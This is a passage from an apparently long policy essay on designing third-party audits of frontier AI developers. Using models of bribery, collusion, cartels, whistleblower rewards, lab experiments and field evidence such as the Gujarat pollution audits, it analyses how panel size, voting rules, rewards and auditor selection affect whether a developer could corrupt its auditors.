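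This makes the design of rewards important. In the example, an auditor's $40 million price consists of a $10 million expected penalty and a $30 million reward. If the regulator pays the reward for an auditor's own adverse report, the whole price is personal. The developer has to pay six of the 11 auditors in full, for a total of $240 million, and collusion is unprofitable. If the regulator instead pays $30 million to every member whenever the panel as a whole reports a problem, an auditor who thinks the others have been bribed no longer expects a reward, so only the $10 million penalty is personal. The developer can then bribe all 11 auditors for about $110 million. Deterring collusion under this group reward would require 21 auditors, nearly twice as many.

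Dal Bó's bribery scheme works only if the developer can see how each auditor reported. If it sees only the outcome, it has to compensate a majority in full. This seems to favour keeping individual reports secret, but secrecy also makes it harder to hold a dishonest auditor responsible. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy is best when voters care mostly about the outcome, and unnecessary when individual accountability is strong. For AI oversight, publishing each auditor's report is probably better, because an auditor's reputation can suffer only if readers know what it signed.

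The developer may not need to make payments conditional on decisive votes. In an example from *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024), a three-member committee needs two votes to pass a proposal, and each member privately knows how much he would dislike it, from 0 to 1. Securing exactly two members costs 2, because each might have the strongest possible objection and knows that his vote will decide the matter. Paying all three costs only about 0.89, because each member is less likely to be decisive and so accepts less. The paper finds that a buyer should bribe at least about 50% more members than it needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that.

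None of these schemes works if the developer must silence every auditor. When one alarm is enough and all the others have kept quiet, each auditor's report is decisive, so the developer has to honour every promise of full compensation and can't make any auditor feel that resistance is pointless. The one-alarm rule therefore doubles the number of auditors the developer must pay and also blocks the schemes that would let it pay them less than their full price.

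A rival buyer makes collusion more expensive, but by less than it first appears. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two sides bidding for votes, where the losing side always gets a last chance to buy some back. Suppose, using invented figures, that a panel of five auditors decides by majority and each auditor's price is $10 million. An insurer would spend up to $60 million to have the problem reported, and can approach the auditors after the developer has.

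If the developer pays only three auditors, the insurer has to win back just one, so the developer must give each of the three $70 million. The total of $210 million is more than the false report is worth. If the developer pays all five, the insurer has to win back three, and $30 million each is enough to stop the insurer. The total is then $150 million, so collusion is profitable again. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) tested this reasoning with people as the two buyers and a fixed rule that decided how seven legislators voted. The players did buy supermajorities, although the theory predicted the exact number and size of their bribes less well.

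The insurer is much more useful under the one-alarm rule, because it only has to win back one auditor. The developer would have to pay each auditor $70 million, and three auditors would be enough to deter the developer.

Under majority rule, a unanimous clean outcome is weak evidence that the auditors were honest, because a developer that had captured the panel cheaply might well have captured every auditor on it.

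### The cost of letting one alarm decide

An honest auditor can raise an alarm about a safe model by misreading a test or overestimating a risk. Suppose each auditor does this 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n auditors raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 26% for six auditors and 66% for 21. If a single alarm blocks a launch, and a blocked launch costs the developer $150 million, as a three-month delay did in the earlier example, false alarms would cost a developer with a safe model, on average, about $40 million per audit with six auditors and $99 million with 21.

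Majority rule almost eliminates isolated mistakes. If each of 11 auditors has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, at least six will do so together about six times in a million. This requires their mistakes to be independent, because a majority doesn't correct mistakes that auditors share. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, tested committees of AI models on 120 requests. Individual models wrongly approved between 19 and 67 requests, while seven-member committees using majority rule wrongly approved between 42 and 50. The median stayed at about 44 or 45, so larger committees were more predictable but no more accurate.

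Whether the false alarms are worth accepting depends on the danger. *What Do We Elect Committees For?* (2016) recommends requiring unanimous approval when approving a bad decision is much worse than rejecting a good one. Unanimity seems right for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but harder to justify for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

The one-alarm rule can also make auditors too reluctant to raise alarms. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) recounts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 finding that requiring a unanimous jury can increase the chance of convicting an innocent person. A juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the others vote to convict, and a juror who realizes this may conclude that the others are probably right. Similarly, an auditor with a mild concern may reason that its alarm will matter only if everyone else found nothing,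 and keep the concern to itself. Auditors have less reason to think this way if they must write down their findings before learning anything about the others' findings, and if they answer for their own reports.

One remedy is to require two alarms to block a release. The developer then has to silence all but one of the auditors, so the panel needs one more member. Seven auditors at $40 million each would still deter the developer, because bribing six would cost $240 million. The chance that false alarms block a safe model falls from 26% to about 4%. Dal Bó makes a similar point about committees in which some members refuse all bribes. If three members in ten are incorruptible, requiring seven votes out of ten is enough to stop a briber from capturing the committee for free. However, a danger found by only one auditor no longer blocks the release, and on a panel of specialists, the sole biologist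 may be the only member able to find a biological danger.

A panel can also separate ordinary concerns from vetoes. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* cites research by Bouton and colleagues which found that unanimity can do worse than majority rule with a right of veto. The panel could settle mild concerns by majority vote, and auditors could save their vetoes for severe problems. To prevent a veto, the developer would still have to silence every auditor who might use one.

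A second-stage review keeps the one-alarm rule but reduces the cost of false alarms. When any auditor raises an alarm, the launch stops for two weeks while new reviewers examine that finding. At $50 million a month, the pause costs the developer about $25 million. Suppose six reviewers each have a 2% chance of wrongly upholding a false alarm, and one of them is enough to uphold it. The review would then dismiss 89% of false alarms. With six auditors at the first stage, the average cost of false alarms falls from about $40 million per audit to about $11 million, including the cost of the pauses.

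The review needs as much protection as the audit, because a developer that fails to silence the auditors can try to bribe the reviewers instead. If a single reviewer can dismiss an alarm and would accept $40 million to do so, the developer can ignore the six auditors and bribe that reviewer. Its cost falls from $240 million to $40 million, which makes collusion profitable again. Requiring all six reviewers to agree before dismissing an alarm keeps the cost at $240 million. Drawing the reviewers at random after the alarm also gives the developer less time to approach them.

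## Setting auditors to expose one another

Rewards for adverse reports can deter collusion, but they are expensive. In the invented example, six auditors that all report the same problem collect about $140 million. The regulator could instead pay an auditor only for showing that another auditor lied. If all the auditors tell the truth, the regulator pays nothing. In some economic models built on this idea, two auditors are enough.

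### Why theory sometimes answers "two"

Kofman and Lawarrée develop the idea in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*. A manager has something to hide from his employer, and two supervisors examine him at the same time. Either supervisor will lie if the bribe is large enough. Both learn the truth without error and obtain proof of it, so if their reports differ, the employer knows which of them lied. The employer then rewards the one who told the truth and punishes the other. If the reports agree, it does neither.

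The manager can't spend more on bribes than he gains from the lie, so he can offer each supervisor at most half of that gain. Kofman and Lawarrée show that collusion fails if the reward for exposing a colleague is larger than the bribe and the punishment for being exposed is at least as large as the bribe. Each supervisor then does better by telling the truth, whether or not he expects his colleague to lie. They consider the punishment condition mild, since people caught taking bribes usually lose far more than the bribe.

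In our example, the developer offers each of two auditors $100 million, payable only if the outcome is clean. An auditor that keeps quiet has a 25% chance of losing $40 million later, so silence is worth $90 million on average if the other auditor also keeps quiet. If the other auditor reports the problem with proof, the silent auditor gets no bribe and is certain to lose the $40 million. The regulator offers $95 million for exposing a false report.

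| What this auditor does | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $90m | −$40m |
| Reports | $95m | 0 |

*All figures are invented.*

Reporting is better in both columns, so neither auditor can trust the other to keep quiet, and the developer has no reason to make the offer. For a panel of n auditors, with G for the developer's gain and qL for the average penalty an auditor expects, the reward has to exceed

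G/n − qL

The required reward is $90 million with two auditors, about $57 million with three and about $23 million with six. With 21 auditors, no reward is needed. This is the earlier price-of-silence condition rearranged, so exposure rewards have to be as large as ordinary ones, and they are cheaper only because the regulator doesn't expect to pay them.

So two auditors are enough only if the reward is very large. A reward of $90 million is 150 times Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate of the fee for a basic audit. The regulator may never have to pay the reward, but the auditors have to believe that it would.

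The model also assumes that auditors never make mistakes. Suppose two honest auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a given flaw. When the flaw exists, there is a 16% chance that a particular auditor misses it and the other finds it. If the regulator treated every disagreement as a lie, an honest auditor would lose an average of $6.4 million in each such audit, over ten times its fee, so few organizations would accept the work. To avoid this, the regulator would need proof that the auditor knew about the flaw or chose not to look, which is often hard to get.

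A large reward also tempts auditors to accuse honest colleagues. Kofman and Lawarrée rule this out by assuming that a supervisor can falsify evidence only with the manager's help. Without that assumption, the earlier formula for invented problems applies, and a $90 million reward would make false accusations profitable unless at least 69% of them were detected.

Auditors could also stage a betrayal. One signs a false report and loses $40 million, the other exposes it and collects $95 million, and they share the $55 million gain without needing a bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée guard against a related trick, in which the manager and a supervisor profit from getting the manager reported, by capping the reward at what the manager gains from the lie. In our example, that cap would be $200 million, which is too high to prevent the staged betrayal. Setting the penalty at least as high as the reward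 would prevent it.

### Sending the second auditor only some of the time

Using two supervisors works well, but Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that the cost of doing everything twice keeps it from being more common. They ask whether the employer could send the second supervisor only sometimes. In their model, no punishment is large enough to make up for the lower chance of a check if supervisors never know whether they are first or second, or if they always know.

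If all the supervisors accept bribes, none of them exposes another, so no one is punished and the size of the punishment doesn't matter. Supervisors who don't know whether they are first or second will accept a bribe well below the reward for exposing the other, because they can collect that reward only if they are second. If they do know, the second demands a bribe equal to the full reward, but the first, expecting the second to be bribed too, asks for almost nothing. The reward can't exceed the manager's gain, so the manager can afford the bribes in both cases.

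Kofman and Lawarrée solve this by having the employer sometimes tell the second supervisor that he is second. A supervisor who knows this also knows that the first one lied, and he won't keep quiet for less than the full reward. The manager can't tell whether the second supervisor knows, and can't afford to pay as if he always did. The first supervisor therefore risks exposure, and the punishment deters him again.

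The scheme needs very large rewards and punishments. Suppose the regulator in our example sends a second auditor half the time after a clean report, and tells that auditor its position half the time. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, which leave out the risk of later exposure, the reward would have to exceed $160 million and the punishment about $440 million. If the regulator always sent both auditors, a reward and a punishment of $100 million each would be enough. Sending the second auditor only half the time would save half the cost of a second audit, or about $300,000. This might be worthwhile for a tax authority with many small cases, and Kofman and Lawarrée suggest the US Internal Revenue Service as an application. For frontier AI models, an audit costs so little relative to the stakes that it makes more sense to send both auditors every time.

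If a regulator can afford only occasional repeat audits, the model implies that it should sometimes tell the second auditor that an earlier one found nothing. It should not let the developer know when it has done so.

### Dividing the work instead of duplicating it

Regulators can also give each examiner a different part of the job. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, model several self-interested regulators who oversee the same firm. Splitting tasks and monitoring among them can reduce each regulator's discretion, and so limit the harm done by one that is captured by the firm. Competition between the regulators also makes collusion easier to prevent.

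Laffont and Martimort find that this result holds as long as the regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. An auditor's hint that it will be lenient in return for continued access may be close to a safe offer, since developers would like lenient treatment whether their models are sound or dangerous. An offer to hide a particular flaw is not safe in this sense, because only a developer with that flaw would want it.

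Dividing the work also makes auditors much less able to expose one another, which is what makes two auditors effective in Kofman and Lawarrée's model. If one auditor tests for biological dangers and another for cyberattacks, neither has the evidence to contradict the other. A developer that wants to hide a biological danger then has to silence only the auditor testing for it. OpenAI's four assessors may have the same weakness. To divide the work and still have auditors check one another, a regulator would have to assign at least two auditors to each part.

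### Paying for betrayal

Computer scientists have written contracts that apply the same reasoning to cloud computing. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) considers a client who pays two cloud companies to run the same calculation and compares their answers. If the companies agree on a wrong answer, they can both skip the work and the client won't notice.

Their first contract, the Prisoner's contract, requires both companies to pay a deposit. If their answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation. A company that cheated loses its deposit, and an honest one receives what remains of it after the third party's fee. Suppose, with invented prices, that the job pays $10, costs $8 to do and costs $25 to repeat. The deposit has to be more than $33, the cost of the job plus the recheck. At $34, two honest companies make $2 each, and two that cheat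 together make $10 each. But a company that is honest while the other cheats makes $11, so each company does better by betraying an agreement to cheat than by keeping it. The two companies can't profit by staging a betrayal, because the reward comes out of the cheat's deposit and the third party takes a share.

Dong and colleagues then show that the companies can defeat this contract by making a second one with each other. The company that proposes cheating, called the ringleader, pays the other a bribe, and both put down further deposits that they lose if they deviate from the plan. With a bribe of $5, deposits of just over $40 are enough to make cheating the best choice for both. The second contract would be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money automatically, so the companies wouldn't need to trust each other or go to court. Real auditors and developers would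 find it harder to enforce a secret agreement, but a developer can partly enforce one by cutting off any auditor that talks.

The client could respond with a larger reward, and the companies with larger deposits, and this could go on forever. The third contract, the Traitor's contract, avoids this escalation. The client promises to refund the penalty of the first company that reports the plot, and to pay that company a reward. The company then delivers the agreed wrong answer in public, so that the secret agreement doesn't punish it, and gives the client the right answer in private. In the example, it makes $16, compared with $15 for staying loyal, while the ringleader loses $39. A company can foresee this, so it never proposes a plot. To discourage false reports, the client also takes a deposit from the informer and keeps it if nobody cheated.

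Competition authorities have long used a similar policy against cartels, secret agreements between firms to fix prices. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to confess pays a reduced fine or none. The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo has argued for also paying that firm a reward from the other firms' fines.

A regulator could offer the same terms to auditors. The first to disclose a corrupt arrangement would keep its licence and receive a reward, even if it had already signed the false report. The offer should probably expire once an investigation begins. Otherwise, an auditor could take the developer's money, wait to see whether anyone became suspicious, and then confess without penalty. Its expected loss would fall from $10 million toward zero, and the developer could buy its silence for less.

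The contracts of Dong and colleagues carry over to AI only in part. They are designed for tasks with one correct answer that a third party can work out. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and the regulator has nobody who can work out which of them is right. The contracts also assume that no money comes in from outside, but in an audit the developer pays the bribe. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit until it outweighs any outside payment. In our example, this would mean deposits of tens of millions of dollars, which a non-profit with a few dozen staff could hardly provide. Security flaws that come with working code are again the most promising case for these contracts.

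### When the parties can bind one another

All these schemes depend on at least one colluder exposing the others. If the developer and every auditor could make one binding agreement, they would compare their combined gains from lying and from telling the truth. The exposure reward would then have little effect, because nobody would be free to collect it. Each auditor would still lose $10 million on average by lying, so the developer would need only a little over $20 million to compensate two auditors and would keep nearly $180 million. Deterring the whole group would take 21 auditors, the same number as with no reward.

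Ordinary rewards for adverse reports deter collusion better here. If the regulator pays every auditor that reports the problem, a group that lies gives up all those payments, so the developer has to compensate the group for them. Exposure rewards are cheap because no one receives them when every auditor is truthful, but this also means that a corrupt group loses nothing by forgoing them.

AI developers and auditors probably can't bind one another completely, since no court would enforce the deal, but they can do so partially. Suppose a developer would take away access worth $12 million from any auditor that exposed the others. The reward would have to rise by that amount, to $102 million for two auditors, about $69 million for three and about $35 million for six. Guaranteed access would again avoid this increase. Secret reporting might also help, but on a panel of two, an auditor that hadn't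 reported would know that the other had.

Kofman and Lawarrée add in a footnote that the two supervisors must not communicate and that repeating the game makes collusion more likely. They think it reasonable to assume no communication when the employer can draw on a very large pool of supervisors, as a government might. But AI auditing has a small pool of specialists who often know one another, and the same few organizations repeatedly examine the same developers.

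### When the same auditors meet again

Economists usually explain the effect of repetition with firms that fix prices. Suppose n equal firms agree to charge a high price and share a yearly profit of Π, so that each earns Π/n. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole Π for one year. After that the agreement collapses and competition drives profits to zero. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year's money relative to this year's, so that a firm with δ at 0.9 regards a dollar next year as worth 90 cents now. Keeping to the agreement is worth Π/n this year, δΠ/n next year, δ²Π/n the year after, and so on, which adds up to

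Π/[n(1 − δ)]

This is at least as much as the one-time gain of Π when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms can therefore sustain the agreement if they weight next year at 0.5 or more, while three firms need about 0.67 and six need about 0.83. A larger group is harder to hold together because each firm's share shrinks while the gain from cheating stays the same. But the limit isn't very strict, since ten firms could still collude at a weight of 0.9. Impatience breaks up collusion in more complicated models too. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico study firms whose costs are private and change over time. They find that the best scheme in a wide range of settings is to keep one rigid price, but that sufficiently impatient firms can't enforce it.

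Auditing differs in what the traitor wins. An auditor that exposes its colleagues gets the reward R once and then loses its place in the scheme. If it keeps quiet, it can make up to G/n − qL in each audit. Collusion can therefore last when

δ ≥ 1 − (G/n − qL)/R

If the reward equals the developer's entire gain and the auditors expect no penalty, this becomes the price-fixing threshold of 1 − 1/n. With smaller rewards, collusion is easier to sustain than in price-fixing. The $95 million reward that deterred two auditors in a single audit no longer deters them if they value the next audit even a tenth as much as the current one.

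The table shows the reward needed when auditors expect the same corrupt deal at every future audit and weight the next one at 0.9.

| Auditors | Reward for a single audit | Reward for repeated audits | Weight at which n firms could fix prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $90m | $900m | 0.50 |
| 3 | $57m | $567m | 0.67 |
| 6 | $23m | $233m | 0.83 |
| 7 | $19m | $186m | 0.86 |
| 21 | None | None | 0.95 |

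*The dollar figures and the 0.9 are invented.*

If we cap the reward at the developer's $200 million gain, as Kofman and Lawarrée would, the smallest sufficient panel rises from two auditors to seven. This exaggerates the problem because we assume that every audit finds something worth $200 million to hide. If only one future audit in four did, the required reward would be about $292 million with two auditors, which is above the cap, and about $184 million with three, so three would be enough.

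Other differences make collusion easier to sustain among auditors than in a cartel. A cartel has to watch for secret price cuts, while a published audit report immediately shows which auditor broke the agreement. The developer also takes part in every round, so it can reward loyal auditors and punish disloyal ones even if the auditors change. But turnover makes collusion harder to sustain by lowering δ, which should include the chance that an auditor will serve again. An auditor that weights next year at 0.9 but has only an even chance of examining the same developer effectively gives next year a weight of 0.45.

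These thresholds show when collusion could last, but people may still be too wary to try it. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* argues that a stricter threshold, which also accounts for what a party gets when it cooperates and others defect, better measures how likely cooperation is. Auditors face a large loss in that case. In our example, without any reward for exposure, an auditor on a panel of two gains $90 million if the other also keeps quiet and loses $40 million if it doesn't. It should accept the deal if it thinks the other is more than 31% likely to keep quiet. On a panel of six, the developer can offer only about $33 million each, and an auditor needs to be at least 63% sure that all five others will keep quiet. If they decide independently, that means being about 91% sure of each.

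Even a reward too small to rule out collusion raises the confidence auditors need in one another before they collude. With two auditors, a $30 million reward for exposure raises it from 31% to 40%, and an $80 million reward raises it to 80%. A regulator that can't promise the $90 million needed to rule out collusion may still get a good deal of deterrence from a smaller reward, provided that auditors doubt one another.

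### Experiments on the size of the group

Experimental economists have tested whether larger groups find it harder to collude. In the usual experiment, participants play firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. The group earns the most if everyone limits production, but each participant is tempted to produce more.

According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler found in 2004 that firms held production down more and colluded more often in markets of two than in markets of four. Roux and Thöni found the same in 2015 in markets where players could not punish one another, and Fonseca and colleagues found in 2018 that collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four to two. The difference between two firms and three is less clear. In 2014, Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two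 firms than with three, but the effect was not statistically significant among the managers who took part.

Collusion might take time to develop, but most such experiments are short, so Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran theirs for 1,200 periods. Earlier work of that length had found that play was very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods and then slowly became more collusive. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found the same pattern with two firms. With four, no market became permanently collusive, and average production always stayed above the level theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate.

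The experiments leave out much of what makes auditing vulnerable, so they don't show that four auditors are enough. No outsider paid the players to cooperate, and several of the results come from treatments in which players could not talk or punish one another. A developer can talk to every auditor and withdraw access from any of them. The experiments still suggest that going from two auditors to four helps more than the price-fixing threshold implies. That threshold rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, and most people would give the next few minutes of a game more weight than that.

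### Does requiring two officials reduce bribery?

Many governments and companies require two people to approve important decisions, which is known as the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a client could send an official a bribe of up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject it, or accept it and then decide whether to do the client a favour. The favour earned the client 16 points, cost the official 4 and cost other participants or a charity 24. Each point was worth five euro cents.

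One official decided alone in some sessions, and two officials had to agree in others. If the two disagreed twice, they could chat for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect. Either official could therefore block the deal, much as either auditor can under the one-alarm rule.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two officials, 47% succeeded when each received the full tripled bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If each had been willing 25% of the time and had decided independently, about 6% would have succeeded. In about a third of cases, the two officials initially disagreed about whether to do the favour. These disagreements ended with the favour 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% of the time with split bribes, although the reluctant official could have refused each time.

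The chat messages help explain why. Of 132 statements, only about 12% mentioned the harm to others, while more than half argued for a strategy to bring in larger bribes later. Officials who worked alone often took a bribe and gave nothing in return, which is dishonest but makes corruption fail. Pairs understood better than single officials that reliable service would bring more bribes, and they rewarded large bribes more consistently.

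Other experiments had different results. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the bribers, requiring two people to agree to pay. The requirement had no effect in a game played once but reduced bribes in a repeated one. Repetition did not help the bribers here, contrary to what the price-fixing argument might suggest. The result is more relevant to how a developer approves payments and favours than to how many auditors examine the developer.

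Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, points to a difference in communication that could explain the conflict. Schickora's officials could talk to each other, while Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not. Groups could also talk in a 2015 experiment by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany, which likewise found no benefit from the principle.

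To test this explanation, Horten ran an experiment with 177 people over five rounds. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and the deal went ahead only if both accepted. In half the conditions, the officials could chat for 30 seconds first. Without the chat, individual officials accepted 50% of bribes and both accepted 25%, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, individual officials accepted 52%, but both accepted 41%. Talking seems to have made the officials' decisions match more often without making either official much more corrupt. The correlation between their decisions rose from 0 to a little under 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

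This evidence is weak because participants received snacks instead of money and the statistical test treated repeated choices by the same people as separate observations. Firms also offered fewer bribes when the officials could chat. But the size of the effect shows how wrong a calculation could be if it assumes that auditors are independent. If half of all auditors were corruptible, both members of a two-auditor panel would be corruptible 25% of the time under independence, but 41% of the time if auditors behaved like these officials.

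None of these experiments tested Kofman and Lawarrée's mechanism. Schickora's officials earned nothing by exposing each other and had to reach a joint decision, as auditors do when they write a single report. If auditors instead filed separate reports before discussing their findings, they would not have the kind of conversation in which many of Schickora's reluctant officials gave in. But the developer deals with every auditor during the audit, so it could still tell each one that the others had already agreed to collude.

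## Deciding who selects and pays the auditors

Penalties and rewards work less well when the developer can choose the auditors. If it knows which three of the ten auditors in the earlier pool are corruptible, it can fill every three-member panel with them, while a lottery would pick those three only once in 120 draws on average.

A larger pool gives such a developer more auditors to choose from. If six of 20 auditors are corruptible, the developer can fill a six-person panel entirely with them, while a lottery would do so once in 38,760 draws on average. A lottery that drew two auditors from the original ten would pick two corruptible ones about 7% of the time. Two randomly chosen auditors therefore protect the public better than six chosen by the developer.

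A developer that selects its own auditors can also spend less on bribes, if every auditor can be bribed at some price. Six auditors at $40 million each were enough to deter collusion under the one-alarm rule. But if $40 million is only the average, and prices are spread evenly from near zero to near $80 million, the developer could choose six auditors who would each accept far less than $40 million.

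| Size of pool | Cost of the six cheapest auditors | Panel needed if the developer picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $153m | 7 |
| 20 | $80m | 10 |
| 40 | $41m | 14 |

*All figures are invented.*

Six auditors drawn by lottery would cost $240 million on average, regardless of the pool's size. But with a pool of ten, about one draw in eight would cost less than $200 million.

A developer rarely knows these prices at first, but it can learn about them legally by rehiring auditors that gave it clean reports and dropping the others. In this kind of auditor shopping, the developer makes no offer that an honest auditor could report.

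### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who selects and pays auditors comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the plant's water and air. The plant hires and pays the auditor.

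The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, auditors and plants both told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. Plants said they paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors probably never took the measurements.

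The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, a lottery assigned each plant its auditor, and a central fund paid a flat $900 per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well the auditors' readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

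Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants under it also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

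Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This fits the price model better than the type model, because the same firm lied or told the truth depending on the pay under each system. The new system also achieved its results with one auditor per plant, with colleges serving as a second examiner for only one reading in five.

Because every plant in the treated group got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped in this group when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. Without the lottery, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If the fee didn't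 cover the cost of measuring, even an auditor assigned by lottery would have a reason to invent readings.

The researchers followed the reform for only two years, and they warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. AI audits also differ from pollution audits, in which two teams can measure the smoke from one boiler the same way and compare it with a legal limit. The closest AI equivalent is a test that a second team can rerun on the same version of a model, but a judgement that a model tends to deceive people is much harder to back-check.

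### When auditors compete for clients

When New York fixed the fee for car emissions tests but let customers choose the tester, stations with more nearby rivals passed more cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations. Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival led stations to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Leniency kept increasing up to about the sixth rival.

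Most stations also repaired cars, so a lenient test could bring in years of repair work. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Competition increased leniency more at newly opened stations than at established ones. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles didn't become more lenient when there were more stations nearby, which suggests that the others did so to compete for customers rather than because their mechanics learned tricks from each other.

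A central fund that pays AI auditors a fixed fee would therefore not be enough if developers could still choose their auditors. New York had already removed price competition among stations, and they competed on leniency instead.

Credit ratings give similar evidence from a market with only three large competitors. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but between 1997 and 2007 the share of ratings issued by a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth to about a third in a typical industry. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two older agencies gave higher and less informative ratings in industries where Fitch had grown more. In one of its estimates, when Fitch's share was low, companies with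 risky ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safe ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could explain part of the pattern, although Becker and Milbourn tested several alternatives and found them unconvincing. They consider both shopping and reputation. Shopping fits less well because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly every bond that Fitch rated. Under the reputation explanation, an agency will displease a client today to protect its future profits, but competition reduces those profits.

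This argument has an awkward consequence for the number of auditors. Suppose the auditors in a pool of size N share total future profits of W equally, and an auditor caught colluding loses its share. L is then W/N. With no reward for reporting problems, silencing a panel of n auditors costs

nqW/N

If every auditor in the pool serves on the panel, n equals N and the cost of collusion is qW. Adding auditors then doesn't raise that cost, because each new auditor has to be paid but also leaves the others with less to lose. In our example, where q is 0.25, the profits at stake would have to exceed $800 million to deter collusion, whether the pool had five members or 50. If only three of ten auditors served on the panel, the profits would have to exceed about $2.7 billion.

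### A board that assigns auditors and a fund that pays them

*Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors of AI systems, or that a central fund pay them. Either arrangement would be unusual. In the paper's survey of ten American third-party audit schemes, the audited party selected and paid the auditor in all six that used private auditors. Regulators selected the auditor only in the four schemes that used public auditors. *Outsider Oversight* also proposes an oversight board to set standards and discipline auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company auditors after Enron.

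A board could accredit a pool of auditors and, for each audit, hold a lottery among those with the right skills. Developers would pay into the fund before the draw, and their contributions would not depend on the audit's result. Each auditor would send its report to the board and the developer at the same time, so that the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft first. At $600,000 each, six auditors would cost $3.6 million, or less than 2% of the $200 million that the false report is worth in our example.

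The developer would probably ask for the right to reject some auditors, perhaps because it doubted their security or they also worked for a rival. These can be good reasons, but vetoes quickly weaken a lottery. In the pool of ten, a developer that vetoed three honest auditors would raise the chance of drawing all three corruptible ones from one in 120 to one in 35. With five vetoes, the chance would be one in ten. The board should therefore rule on these objections itself, on stated grounds, and preferably before the draw.

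The board is also a target for collusion. If a single official could secretly rearrange the draw, the developer would need to win over only that official. A public lottery that anyone can verify would reduce this risk, but it does little good if only three auditors can test for a particular danger, since the same three would serve every time.

Even with a perfect lottery, the developer controls access to its models and can use that control to influence an auditor, no matter who pays the fee. Standard terms of engagement could guarantee access in advance, along with a minimum amount of testing time and the right to publish findings. Auditors then wouldn't have to bargain over these points individually, and a developer couldn't offer one of them better terms in return for a gentler report. Some terms would still need to vary, because a test for biological dangers requires more secrecy than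 one for bad tax advice. The board could approve exceptions and publish the reasons for them.

Public auditors, an alternative to a private pool, don't need fees from developers, and a legislature can give them legal powers to obtain access. But their staff may still hope for jobs in industry, and governments may want a national company to succeed. Public testing can also be poor without collusion. *Outsider Oversight* notes that the US standards institute, NIST, failed for years to measure whether facial recognition worked equally well for different racial groups, until outside researchers published their own audit. If a panel had both public and private members, a developer trying to collude with them would at least have to offer different favours to different auditors.

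### Licensed verifiers that compete

A popular proposal in American AI policy would have auditors compete instead of being assigned. The government would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023. The non-profit Fathom promotes another, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents it as a voluntary scheme in which developers earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

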